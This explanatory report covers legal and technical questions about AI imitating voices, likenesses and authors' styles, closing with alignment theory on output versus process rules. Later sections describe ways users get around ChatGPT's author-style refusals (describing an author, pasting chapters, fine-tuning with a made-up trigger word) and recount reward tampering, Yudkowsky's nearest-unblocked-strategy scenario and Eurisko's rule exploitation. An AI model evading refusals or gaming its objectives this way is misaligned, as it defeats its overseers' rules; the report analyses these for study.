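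Google's claim that it used a paid actor may not end the case even if true, because Ula Hedwig, the singer who imitated Midler, was paid too. Google's casting instructions could matter more than its training data. Greene's claim looks weak if Google asked for a warm, conversational man in his forties, but much like Midler's if Google named him. His claim under section 3344 is harder to sustain either way, since *Midler* suggests that the voice Google used would be the actor's.

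### Why 53–60% is not a probability of copying

Greene also had a voice-recognition company compare his broadcasts with the NotebookLM host. The company reported a confidence rating of 53–60% that Google had trained the software on his voice. Its scale runs from −100% to 100%, and it considers anything above 50% a "relatively high" indication that two samples come from the same speaker.

These figures can't be probabilities, because a probability can't be negative. The complaint mentions cosine similarity when it compares the host with other NPR presenters, so the main score may also be a cosine similarity, multiplied by 100. If so, the angle between the two voices' lists of numbers is 53 to 58 degrees. We can't tell from the angle alone how often two strangers' voices are this close.

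As with similar songs in a copyright case, the score is useful as evidence only if one knows how much more common it is for the same speaker than for different speakers. This likelihood ratio depends heavily on which different speakers one chooses. Suppose, with invented figures, that two recordings of the same person score 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that all scores follow a bell curve. A score of 0.55 then has these likelihood ratios:

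| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | Likelihood ratio at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of every kind | 0.05 | 0.12 | About 2,300 |
| Trained male presenters of similar age and accent | 0.25 | 0.12 | About 9 |

If the odds were 1:100 before the test, the first comparison would raise them to 23:1, and the second only to about 1:11.

The company compared the host with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity. This helps Greene because it suggests that the match does not come from a general public-radio manner. A comparison with Google's actor would be much more useful. If the actor's ordinary speech matched the host almost perfectly and also scored 0.55 against Greene, the natural similarity between the two men's voices would explain the match.

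Nobody chose Greene for comparison before hearing the host. If the voice had sounded this close to another presenter's, that presenter's friends would have noticed too. Suppose there are 5,000 well-known presenters and that an unrelated voice sounds this close to any given one of them once in 10,000 cases. The chance that a new voice matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 39%.

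The company's chief executive concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice, but the score does not show this, because the software measures at most whether two voices sound like the same person's. In a later audio comparison, NotebookLM summarized episodes of Greene's own podcast. Unrelated documents would have made a cleaner test because they would not have contained his words.

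### How voice and face recognition set thresholds

Banks that recognize customers by voice need the kind of error rates that Greene's complaint did not include. Engineers measure the false match rate by comparing many pairs of recordings from different people and finding the share that score above the threshold t. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below t. Raising t reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so a bank that fears fraud will choose a high threshold and turn away more of its own customers.

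Researchers often report the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck's *ECAPA-TDNN* (2020) reported 0.87% on a standard set of celebrity interviews, and later systems do better. Still, at a false match rate of 1%, a voice built to resemble nobody would match about 3.4 million of the 340 million people in the United States.

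Face recognition can be much stricter. Apple says a random stranger has less than a one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID, but warns that twins and siblings are more likely to succeed.

In a study for the U.S. standards agency NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that false match rates also differed between demographic groups, often by factors of 10 to more than 100. If a company applied one threshold to everyone, invented faces from some groups would seem to match real people far more often than those from other groups.

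But people sue over a resemblance because somebody has already noticed it, so the pairs in these cases are not random. *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities* (Joshi, Esteller and colleagues, 2022) studied 32 pairs of unrelated lookalikes found by the photographer François Brunelle. In half of the pairs, all three face recognition programs grouped the two people together. A false match rate of one in a million is therefore a poor guide to the cases a court would see.

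Software can also miss an imitation that people recognize. In *I-vectors Meet Imitators* (2013), Hautamäki and colleagues tested two speaker verification systems on a professional Finnish impersonator's imitations of five public figures. The imitations only slightly increased the better system's rate of accepting the wrong person. Impersonators exaggerate a person's rhythm and favorite phrases, while these systems mainly measured the sound spectrum of the voice. Under the instruction in *Waits*, listeners' mistaken belief would count even if the software found no match.

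### Voices taken from recordings, characters and names

In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), the source of the voices was much clearer than in Greene's case. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had recorded scripts for clients they met online, and later alleged that the company Lovo was selling synthetic versions of their voices under other names. A New York federal judge rejected most of their copyright claims because copyright does not cover "imperfect mimicry" of a voice (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*).

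The trademark claims failed too. The judge accepted that using the actors' voices could confuse customers, but Lovo had sold the voices as a product rather than using them to show who made it (Tushnet, 2025, *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*). The actors could continue with claims under New York's publicity statute, which protects any living person, famous or not, whereas Midler's common-law claim required a widely known voice.

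Japan has no statute on voices. Its courts developed the right of publicity, which the Supreme Court recognized for names and portraits in 2012. The actor Kenjiro Tsuda asked the Tokyo District Court to order the deletion of more than 180 TikTok videos whose narrator sounded like him. The account, called "Nanami" after one of his best-known characters, had over 200,000 subscribers. The defendant argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely sounded like Tsuda's.

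On September 30, 2026, Judge Aya Takahashi held that a voice, like a portrait, is a symbol of personality. She concluded that using a person's voice without permission infringes publicity rights when there is an "obvious intention" to exploit its commercial appeal, according to KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026) reports that Tsuda still lost because the videos were already gone from TikTok and its servers.

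Accounts differ on whether Takahashi applied this rule to Tsuda himself. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that she left open whether anyone had infringed his rights, while KSL's coverage suggests she had his voice specifically in mind. Either way, the rule depends on intent, so it would probably not cover an accidental soundalike. The account's name would have helped to show intent here because it led viewers to think of Tsuda, as the game board led viewers to think of Vanna White. The Japan Actors' Union has made a similar point about draft government guidance, under which a character's name alone can identify the actor.

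Names are also central to a proposed class action in Massachusetts. Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse the music generator Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes (Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). They say a user can type an artist's name and receive songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. Suno responds that entering a prompt is the user's act, that it replaces names with genre descriptions, and that nobody owns a style.

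On November 24, 2026, the plaintiffs added 16 more acts, including The Chicks, and extended the case to Suno's newest model. Suno says it trained that model only on licensed music, but the plaintiffs say it still imitates artists by name. If both are right, the court will have to decide whether a company can infringe someone's identity without using their recordings unlawfully. On November 25, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because of the new complaint, and Suno can raise its arguments again.

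### What the statutes forbid

Legislators have written their thresholds in quite different words. The table compares two American statutes, a U.S. Senate bill and a Danish proposal.

| Rule | Threshold | Who judges | Is an accidental lookalike covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill, on the Senate calendar since June 2026 | "Highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as the individual | A court, with no observer named | Probably, but liability depends on knowledge or notice |
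| Take It Down Act, federal law since May 2025 | "Indistinguishable" from an authentic picture of the individual | A "reasonable person" who views the whole picture | Possibly, if generated, but the crime requires knowing publication |
| ELVIS Act, in force in Tennessee since July 2024 | "Readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" | A court, with no observer named | Arguably, but liability depends on knowledge |
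| Danish government proposal of 2025 | A realistic digital imitation of someone's personal characteristics | A court, with no observer named | Unclear, since "imitation" may imply an original that the maker had in mind |

"Readily identifiable" and "indistinguishable" are different standards. A cartoon of a president is easy to identify, but nobody would mistake it for a photograph, while an invented face can look real without resembling anyone the viewer knows. The NO FAKES bill requires both realism and identifiability, so it would not cover Samsung's robot. It would not cover Hedwig's singing either, because it applies only to computer-generated replicas, but a Tennessee court could treat her performance as a simulation of Midler's voice.

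The Take It Down Act has a high threshold and covers only intimate pictures, authentic or generated, that someone publishes without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request, which leaves very little time to tell a person from a lookalike. If an adult performer publishes her own photographs, and a woman who resembles her mistakes them for pictures of herself and asks for their removal, a cautious platform might well delete them even though the performer has broken no rule.

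The ELVIS Act can also make people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorization. A tool sold for cloning one singer's voice fits that description, but a general voice generator probably does not.

Denmark's government proposed adding its rule to the Copyright Act, effective March 31, 2026. Protection would last until 50 years after a person's death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Although the rule would be part of copyright law, a person would not have to create anything to be protected.

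### When the lookalike is a real person

A rule that protects one person's likeness can limit how another person uses their own face. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Dior had photographed Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, among real celebrities at a fictional wedding. A New York judge banned the advertisement, but said Reynolds could still use the resemblance at parties or on stage, as long as she did not pass as Onassis in advertising. The following year, in *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a federal judge let a Woody Allen lookalike keep working on the condition that he insist on clear disclaimers.

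The advertisers had hired both lookalikes because of the resemblance. An actor who was not hired for a resemblance has a much stronger claim to be left alone. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice after Scarlett Johansson called it "eerily similar" to hers. *The Washington Post* reported that a different actress had recorded it in her natural voice, and that OpenAI had hired her months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, first approached Johansson. Altman had encouraged the comparison by posting the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI system. The actress had no part in that post, but the withdrawal removed her voice from the product.

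Strict protection could affect many people who naturally sound like someone famous. If the invented figures for presenters also applied to protected voices, about 39% of newcomers would sound too much like somebody famous. Trademark law can reasonably favor whoever used a name first because the later business can choose another, but an actor cannot choose another natural voice. An unknown actor is also less able than a famous one to pay for a lawsuit.

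Drafters could exempt a synthetic voice made from the ordinary speech of a real person who consented, unless the company chose or promoted the voice for its resemblance to someone else. The company in the invented case could then keep its voice, but the company that auditioned forty actors to find the closest match could not. Midler would still have a claim. However, the outcome would depend on casting records, and a careful company could avoid writing down the broadcaster's name.

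It would also leave the broadcaster without a remedy when the resemblance is honest. A label could prevent confusion, as in the trademark cases, but it would not help against a publisher who knows the voice belongs to someone else and chooses it because it is cheaper.

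## Rules against imitating a style

In October 2022, Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, who works in the animation industry. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.) Kalu posted the new model on Reddit for anyone to download. In *Elements of Style*, Sobel (2024) compares the model's pictures with Mengert's and finds clear differences in composition but the same overall look. The model's pictures resemble her work in general more than any one illustration.

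A style is harder to specify as a reference than a drawing or a voice. Sobel defines style as a holistic attribute of a work or group of works, made up of many expressive choices. For an illustrator, these could include line thickness, colors and how faces are simplified. No single picture has to show all of them, so there is no original to compare with the output. The choices also change over a career, so anyone drafting a rule against imitating Picasso would have to decide whether it covers the Blue Period, Cubism or both.

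An artist also shares many of these choices with teachers, followers and other people who work in the same genre. Write A for the artist's works and G for works by other people in that genre. One could then measure how much more an output y resembles the artist than the genre:

> excess similarity = average of sim(y, a) over all a in A − average of sim(y, g) over all g in G

Suppose an output scores 0.72 on average against one illustrator's pictures and 0.70 against other picture books. The excess is only 0.02, so the output mainly looks like a picture book. If the other books had scored 0.50, the excess would be 0.22. As with the voice comparison in Greene's case, the result depends on who chooses the comparison group. Almost any illustrator's work looks distinctive beside a random sample of pictures from the web, but it may not beside the work of her former classmates.

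### Can copyright protect a style?

Some American decisions support the common claim that nobody can copyright a style. In 2020, a federal court in Michigan rejected a man's claim to own the copyright in "the anime art style". In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), another court explained that Picasso could have a copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but any other artist could still paint three women in the Cubist manner.

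*Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) had the opposite outcome. Saul Steinberg had drawn a famous *New Yorker* cover showing a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, with the rest of the world squeezed into the distance. A poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* used the same idea, facing east. The judge accepted that anyone could use the idea, but he called style "one ingredient of 'expression'" and ruled for Steinberg. The two pictures shared spiky lettering, a strip of blue sky, a red horizon and some nearly identical buildings.

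Sobel argues that the popular slogan is therefore wrong as a description of the law. Copyright can protect a combination of choices that it does not protect individually, as in the greeting card case. He adds that courts regularly find protected expression that extends over several works. In 1995, for example, a California judge protected James Bond as a character developed over sixteen films. Sobel does not say that the law should protect style, and he acknowledges powerful arguments for narrower protection.

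He also explains why courts find such cases hard. Judges often say that they cannot divide a picture into elements, as some tests for substantial similarity require. Similarity of style, which is the kind image generators produce, is the hardest to divide.

Sobel's argument is strongest when a plaintiff can point to a specific combination in a specific work, as Steinberg could. Mengert would have to describe a combination that runs through 32 illustrations. A broad description would cover much of the animation industry and start to look like an unprotected idea, while a narrow one might not fit the new pictures. The slogan is not always true, but it may still predict the result of most lawsuits about a whole career.

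### Can measurement separate an artist from a genre?

Scholars have long measured written style, mainly to find out who wrote a disputed text. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the *Federalist Papers*, essays from 1787 and 1788 that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison hardly used it, and the disputed essays matched Madison's usage.

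John Burrows turned this idea into a general method called Delta in 2002. The program takes the most common words in a collection, such as "the", "and" and "but". For each word, it calculates how far a text's rate of use lies above or below the average for the collection, measured in standard deviations. This figure is the word's z-score. The distance between a text y and an author A is the average difference in z-scores over n words:

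> Δ(y, A) = [|z₁(y) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(y) − zₙ(A)|] ÷ n

If a disputed text differs from one author by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 on three words, the distance is about 0.27. If it differs from another author by 1.4, 1.1 and 1.1, the distance is 1.2. The first author is therefore the better candidate. In practice, the method uses a hundred words or more. Newer studies add other features. Alsadhan (2026), for example, compared AI imitations of Walt Whitman, William Wordsworth, Donald Trump and Barack Obama with the originals using word categories, readability and how predictable the text is.

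Delta works because writers pay little attention to how often they use "the" or "but". For the same reason, it is a poor basis for a rule against imitation. Readers recognize Stephen King by his small towns and slow dread, and a skilled imitator can reproduce those without matching how often he uses "but". An attribution program can correctly report that King did not write a text, but the rule depends on whether the text is too much like his. Chatbots also have their own habits. According to Scientific American, ChatGPT tends to use standard grammar and academic phrases rather than slang, so a program may detect an imitation that still pleases King's readers.

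To compare pictures, researchers use embeddings. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues (2024) trained an embedding model for style, using tags for artists, mediums and movements. A high similarity score could therefore mean that two pictures look like the same painter's work, or only that both are watercolors.

In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) tested whether general-purpose embeddings can separate these possibilities. He selected 320 paintings from four movements, with eight painters per movement and ten works per painter. A program used CLIP to find each painting's five closest neighbors and assigned it to the most common movement among them. He then repeated the test without the painter's other works, so the program could not label a Dalí Surrealist just by matching it to other Dalís. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

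| Movement | Correct with all works available | Correct without the painter's other works |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Cubism | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Impressionism | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Surrealism | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| All | 86.9% | 76.6% |

Recognizing individual painters accounted for about ten percentage points of the original accuracy, but the amount varied widely by painter. The program identified Arshile Gorky as the painter of 90% of his works, but it placed only 20% of them in Abstract Expressionism when his other paintings were missing. The Cubists were the hardest to tell apart. A rule against imitating Gorky might be workable with this measure, but a rule against imitating Georges Braque would probably also cover Picasso's work.

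The pattern was similar with three other embeddings, one of which was trained only on pictures. But the paintings were small thumbnails, and with only eight painters in a movement, a single painter can change the result a lot. The program may also recognize some painters by their subjects, such as Edgar Degas by his many ballet dancers, which anyone is free to paint.

### Professional writers against fine-tuned models

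Readers can judge style without any of these measures. In a large experiment reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked writers and language models to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The 28 writers came from leading American master's programs in creative writing, and three of them wrote a passage for each author. They earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and worked from 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

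GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors as ebooks and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They divided each book into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's text. They excluded the original passages that the writers were imitating from the training data.

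The same 28 writers and 516 readers with college degrees, recruited online, then judged pairs of passages. The writers never judged their own. Each pair contained one human and one AI passage, without labels. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In another, they saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation that better captured its style and voice. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The rows for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

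| AI passage | Judges | Closer in style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Expert writers | 29% | 27% |
| Prompted model | General readers | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | Expert writers | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | General readers | 80% | 70% |

The odds ratios can sound more dramatic than these percentages. The ratio is 8.16 for the experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning. It divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so a 74% preference for the AI passage gives (0.74 ÷ 0.26)², or about 8.

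Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference and made the text much harder to detect as AI-generated. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, and the amount of text available for training made little difference. Training a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that their writers would charge $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The model costs exclude the work of turning raw text into a publishable book.

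The fine-tuned passages copied little wording. Their ROUGE-L scores against the authors' original passages were between 0.16 and 0.23, whereas *CopyBench* counted literal copying only above 0.8. The researchers also checked that no passage repeated its training data word for word. Such models may still be able to recite books. IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies* describes a later study in which researchers extracted text from books by many other authors after fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels.

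The experiment compared the models with other imitators, so it doesn't show whether readers prefer a fine-tuned model to Atwood herself. Each fine-tuned model produced only one passage, so the 4,320 judgments of fine-tuned text concern 30 AI passages. The general readers rarely agreed with one another, so a rule that relied on their judgment would need a large panel. On the other hand, these models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

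### Market harm without copied sentences

Copyright lets a writer sound like Atwood. But the fine-tuned model sounds like her because someone copied her books to train it, and American courts have to decide whether such copying is fair use. One factor they consider is how the copying affects the market for the original works. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a cheap imitation can damage that market even if it repeats none of her sentences, because a reader may buy it instead of one of her books.

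In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), federal judge Vince Chhabria accepted the theory of market dilution, although he ruled for Meta. He reasoned that a model can produce millions of competing books, and that a sale lost to a book in the same genre still counts as a loss. The U.S. Copyright Office takes a similar view but calls it "uncharted territory".

The theory combines the two types of rule from the start of this report. The wrong is copying the input, and the output is evidence of the harm. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that a thousand people who write romances after reading Barbara Cartland compete with her without infringing her copyright. A thousand machine-made romances could have the same effect on her sales, but the developer would have made copies in order to produce them.

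To succeed, authors would have to show that a model can produce substitutes for their books, that these substitutes compete in the same market, and that they reduce the books' sales. They would also have to compare this with a world in which developers could not copy the books. The experiment is good evidence that models can produce short substitutes. It contains no sales figures, and its readers did not know which passages came from AI, whereas buyers might. It also can't fully represent a world without copying, since the original GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the authors' books.

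Chhabria suspected that famous authors with loyal readers would lose little and that newcomers would lose more. Chakrabarty and colleagues doubt this because the models imitated famous voices so well. But a loyal reader may want a book by Atwood, not just one that sounds like her, and a blind test can't measure that preference because it hides who wrote the text.

### Attribution instead of a ban

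In *The New Art Forgers*, Geddes opposes the theory of market dilution. She calls its standard "substitutive similarity" because it depends on whether one work can replace another in the market, not on whether they share protected expression. She reads Chhabria's opinion as requiring a single competing work to be substantially similar to the original before it counts, while millions of works may count if they are merely "similar enough". She warns that this standard could spread and make human artists liable for borrowing a theme or style.

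Chhabria discussed market dilution only as part of fair use, where someone has already copied the original works. A novelist who reads Cartland and writes a romance makes no such copy and needs no fair use defense. Geddes's concern is therefore about where the doctrine may lead, and it becomes more pressing if courts start to treat competition itself as the legal wrong.

Geddes proposes that Congress strengthen attribution rights, which entitle creators to credit for their work. A law written for AI could require each output's metadata to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. A buyer who likes a picture could then find the artist behind its style. She argues that this would protect artists' reputations without restricting later artists.

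In 2023, the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style on sale under his name. Accurate labels would help his buyers. A label for Kalu's model could easily list its 32 illustrations, although Stable Diffusion had already trained on a vast number of other pictures. For a general model, buyers would learn almost nothing from a full list. To make a short one, someone would have to work out which pictures mattered, with all the difficulties of measuring dependence on training data. A label wouldn't stop a client who knows Mengert's name and prefers the free version.

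Crediting sources can also create problems. The historian Laura Beers recounts that the journalist Julia Angwin sued the owners of Grammarly in March 2026 over a tool that offered editorial feedback in the voices of various writers. Angwin alleges that the company misappropriated her identity and those of other writers. An attribution law would have to let a company name its sources without implying that they endorse the product.

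There are reasons to leave style free even if attribution fails. Braque and Picasso developed Cubism by borrowing from each other, and an exclusive right for either would have excluded the other. If the first successful writer in a style owned it, Agatha Christie's heirs might be able to charge anyone who writes a mystery with the suspects gathered in a country house. Students also learn by imitation, and many never fully lose their teacher's style. But these practices developed when imitating someone well took years of work. Geddes acknowledges that this difficulty used to protect artists and that AI has almost removed it.

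### ChatGPT's refusals in July 2026

Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest a compromise in which developers may train general models on copyrighted books but must block imitations of individual authors, except for parody. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI adopted something similar for ChatGPT without announcing it.

On July 15, the research outlet No Latency published an audit of 35 responses from five chatbots. The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By July 27, Ars Technica's testers found that it also avoided requests to imitate dead authors, including Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. It still offered an author's broad traits. Hajdari's *Copyright win* describes how it offered "small-town dread" to a user who asked for Stephen King and wrote a 750-word story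 about hardship in the Depression for one who asked for John Steinbeck.

No Latency found that other companies' chatbots handled requests to imitate an author's style differently. Perplexity refused when the author was living, and *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also refused when the author was dead. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added caveats, while Google's Gemini complied without any. The audit averaged seven responses per chatbot, which is enough to show that the systems differed but not how consistently each one behaved.

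The rule in ChatGPT is also hard to infer. Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* tested a request for Agatha Christie's style, and the chatbot refused, saying that her works are still under copyright. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI had moved the line from living authors to authors still in copyright. That doesn't explain the case of Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose novels have long been free to copy. Keverenge found that ChatGPT would still imitate Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe. Copyright only partly explains the Christie refusal too, since several of her early novels, including *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, are in the public domain in the United States. A chatbot's account of why it refused is also generated text and may not match the rule that OpenAI applied.

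OpenAI may simply want to keep a safe distance from the authors who are suing it. The Next Web found no corresponding rule for text in the behavior specification OpenAI published the previous December.

### A rule that looks for a name

The reported refusals depend mainly on the request. ChatGPT declines when a user asks for the style of a protected author, whatever the finished text would have looked like. Of the five parts of a resemblance rule, the reference here is the author's name, and the test is whether the user asked for that author's style. No one has to measure similarity, choose a threshold, or judge the result.

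A test of this kind can therefore be wrong in both directions:

| Request | Names a protected author? | Likely output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limerick about homework in Stephen King's style | Yes | A joke that resembles King very little | Refused |
| The next chapter of a King novel, in his exact voice | Yes | A close imitation | Refused |
| "Continue in the same voice", with ten pages of King pasted in | No | A close imitation | Allowed |
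| A horror story set in a small town | No | A story typical of the genre | Allowed |

Hajdari notes that a user may still get an imitation by describing an author's style without giving the name. The description can be as short as "the author of *Carrie*," which identifies King. "Kafkaesque" does contain a name, but it usually refers to a mood. A developer could add these phrases to the test, but would then have to decide whether a user who writes "Dickensian" wants Dickens's style or only subjects such as orphans and fog.

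Users can get around the test more easily by fine-tuning a model. Chakrabarty and colleagues included the author's name in every training example, but a user with control of a model could replace it with a made-up word that no list of names would contain. The model would learn to write like Atwood whenever a prompt included that word. A refusal in ChatGPT also doesn't affect models that people run on their own computers.

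The refusals also cover names unevenly. SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* reports that they extend to some Malaysian authors, such as Ahadiat Akashah. A new novelist whose name the model does not recognize may get no protection. The model probably can't imitate her from her name alone, but anyone who owns her book can paste in a few chapters and ask for an imitation.

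The test does have practical advantages. It takes little computation, it can run before the model writes anything, and users can understand why it blocked their request. It also avoids punishing people for coincidental similarity, because a person who asks for King by name has King in mind. The advertising agency in *Midler* likewise had a particular singer in mind, although to win her case Midler also had to show that the imitation was convincing.

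The refusal may change the output very little. When Keverenge asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* in King's style, ChatGPT declined to mimic his phrasing but supplied a version that it said "captures the hallmarks of his style". Engadget thought the refusal to imitate Christie was closer to a disclaimer than a firm no. Researchers could test whether the policy reduces imitation by giving readers pairs of ChatGPT passages, one written before the change and one after, and asking which is closer to King.

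OpenAI could instead test the finished text and block anything too close to a protected author's work. This would catch the pasted chapters and permit the limerick. But it would also block a mystery that resembled Christie's only by chance.

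## Output rules and process rules in alignment theory

OpenAI's refusals depend on what a user asks for, while a filter on finished text would depend on what the model writes. Alignment researchers face the same choice when they specify how an AI system must behave. They can restrict what it produces, how it produces it, or what it tries to produce.

### One melody under three constraints

An output constraint names a set B of forbidden outputs and limits the probability that the system produces one of them. With ε for the limit, it requires for every prompt x that

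> P(y is in B | x) ≤ ε

Under a resemblance rule without a causal condition, the set B of banned outputs contains every output y whose similarity sim(y, c) to some protected reference c is at least a threshold t. A process constraint restricts how an output is produced, for example by limiting the inputs a system uses or the steps it takes. An intent constraint restricts the goal behind the output.

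Suppose a podcaster asks a music model for a cheerful tune, and the result matches the chorus of a song that a schoolteacher recorded in 1994 and gave to forty friends on cassette. The song is not online, and nobody at the company has heard of it. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows vary the facts.

| What happened | "Do not produce a tune that matches a protected song" | "Do not train on songs without a license" | "Do not try to imitate a song" |
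|---|---|---|---|
| The model never had the song, but the tune matches it | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| The song was in the training data without a license, and the tune matches it | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| The song was in the training data without a license, but the tune resembles nothing | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| A friend of the teacher describes the song and asks for an imitation, but the result is unlike it | Kept | Kept | Broken |

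The output rule does not cover unlicensed use that leaves no trace in the tune, or failed imitations. The process rule does not cover coincidental resemblance. The intent rule covers neither coincidental resemblance nor the memorized song, and George Harrison would not have been liable under it, because he did not know he was copying.

The three also need different evidence. A company with complete records can show what it trained on. To show with 95% confidence that its model matches a protected song at most once in a million tunes, it would need about three million test tunes without a match, and a way to recognize matches. The teacher's chorus would have passed this test. A model's intent is even harder to show, because a model that picks one note after another may have no goal concerning any particular song. The user's intent is easier to judge, from the request.

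### Supervising process or outcomes

Alignment researchers debate a related question about how to train systems. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for supervising process in a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organization that was building an AI research assistant. In their terms, a process-based system breaks a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. Developers of an outcome-based system adjust the whole system to improve the final result.

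Their example of the process-based approach is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, although nobody had launched similar telescopes to see how they did. Their contrasting example is MuZero, a program that plays chess and Go at expert level. One of its networks looks like a model of the game, but the developers trained all its networks together to win, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognize.

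Ought gives two reasons to prefer process. Some outcomes arrive too late to learn from, such as the effects of a policy after thirty years. And a system that people reward for good-looking results may learn to fake good results, for example by tampering with a sensor.

Both reasons apply to the melody. A developer could train the music model on listeners' ratings and subtract points whenever a detector finds a match. The model would never lose points for matching the teacher's song, since the match might be discovered ten years later or never. The developer could instead build a system that chooses chords, writes a short motif, checks it against a database and then develops it, with a musician reviewing how well it does each step. A record of those steps would help show that the tune did not come from the teacher, but the tune could still match hers.

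Ought itself describes a practical weakness in the case for process. Developers can nearly always raise a system's score by training all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. Ought hopes that developers of process-based systems could prevent this by rejecting any change that makes a component's role unclear. A reader replied that maintainers would face strong pressure to drop this requirement. Complicated processes can also be hard to check, just as a bug can be hard to find in thousands of lines of code.

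In 2022 the essay described the contest between the two approaches as undecided. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, an experiment on school mathematics from the same year, found that rewarding only final answers gave similar accuracy with less labeling work, but that feedback on individual steps reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers. Outcome-based training has since become more common. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, trained its 2025 reasoning model R1 largely by rewarding correct final answers.

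### The nearest permitted output

A system trained on outcomes searches for whatever scores best, and a ban removes only some of its options, so it can turn to the closest one still allowed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, described this in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains technical subjects.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize every listed drug, and it starts to research an unlisted one. After further patches it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to administer it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take it voluntarily.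 The programmers block each plan, and the system goes back to helping with the garbage. Once it is too capable for them to edit, it finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

The system's goal in round i is U_i, and its best available plan is X_i. The programmers add a penalty P_i that covers X_i, which gives a new goal U_(i+1). When more options become available, the best plan under the new goal often differs from X_i just enough to avoid P_i.

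Yudkowsky expects this under three conditions. First, the system must be searching for something, so that whatever made the blocked plan attractive also makes similar plans attractive. Second, there must be too many possible plans for anyone to list all the close substitutes. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the center square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess has far too many positions to list, but a chess program needs no patches of this kind because the rules define a win.

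A real example comes from a reader's comment on a later essay. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game. The rules required some ships to stay back from battle as fuel tenders, so Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, but the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet.

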